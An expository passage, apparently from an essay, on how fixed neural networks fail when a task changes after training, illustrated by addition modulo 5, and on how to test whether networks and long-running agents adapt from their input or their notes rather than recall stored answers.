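The change of one hour also shows why it is partly right to call a fixed network a table. The network for addition modulo 5 trained on all 25 possible pairs. After the change, 1 + 2 should give 4, but the network still outputs 3. It will do so however often someone asks, because nothing in its input shows that the task has changed. This is true of both the storing network and the adding network. Training on every possible input can't guarantee that the right answers will stay the same.

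A designer who expects such changes could include a recent example in the input, such as "1 + 2 is now 4". This gives 3,125 possible inputs, because there are 25 pairs to ask about, 25 pairs that could serve as the example and five possible answers to the example. If the only possible change is to move every answer by the same number of hours, each input has one right answer, and a fixed network can train on them all. It could then adapt to any such change, whether it works out the number of hours or looks up the answer in a table of 3,125 entries.

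But the designer had to foresee the kind of change. If any answer could change independently of the others, there would be 5^25 possible tables, about 3 × 10^17, and one example would give no information about the other 24 pairs. A network can be right on every scenario in a list that fully covers a task and the changes someone has thought of, and still be unable to handle a different change.

### Testing for adaptation

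A test of whether a fixed network learns from its input must use a task whose answers the network could not have stored. New Markov chains and new items with random labels meet this requirement, but new sequences from old chains do not. Asking about a familiar item with no helpful example in the input tests only recall. A tester could also make the input conflict with what the network stored, by listing a familiar item with the opposite label. The network is using its input if it gives the new label, and recalling what it stored if it gives the old one.

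A system meant to improve over months of use needs a different test. Xu and colleagues propose letting an agent work with individual concepts for many sessions, then giving it tasks that combine them in new ways. They would compare agents that retrieve past cases, retrieve summaries of rules, update their weights, or combine retrieval with weight updates, all with the same experience and computing power. Each agent would take the test once with its notes and once without them.

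An agent has adapted if it gets better at new combinations as it gains experience, whereas correctly answering questions about its earlier sessions shows only recall. If the improvement disappears when the agent's notes are removed, it was in the notes; otherwise, it is in the weights. An agent that improves only with its notes has still adapted as a whole system, provided that it will always have them.

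When a network adapts by changing its weights, an earlier check of every possible input may no longer hold. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at the 2026 Davos meeting that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for models that keep learning after release.
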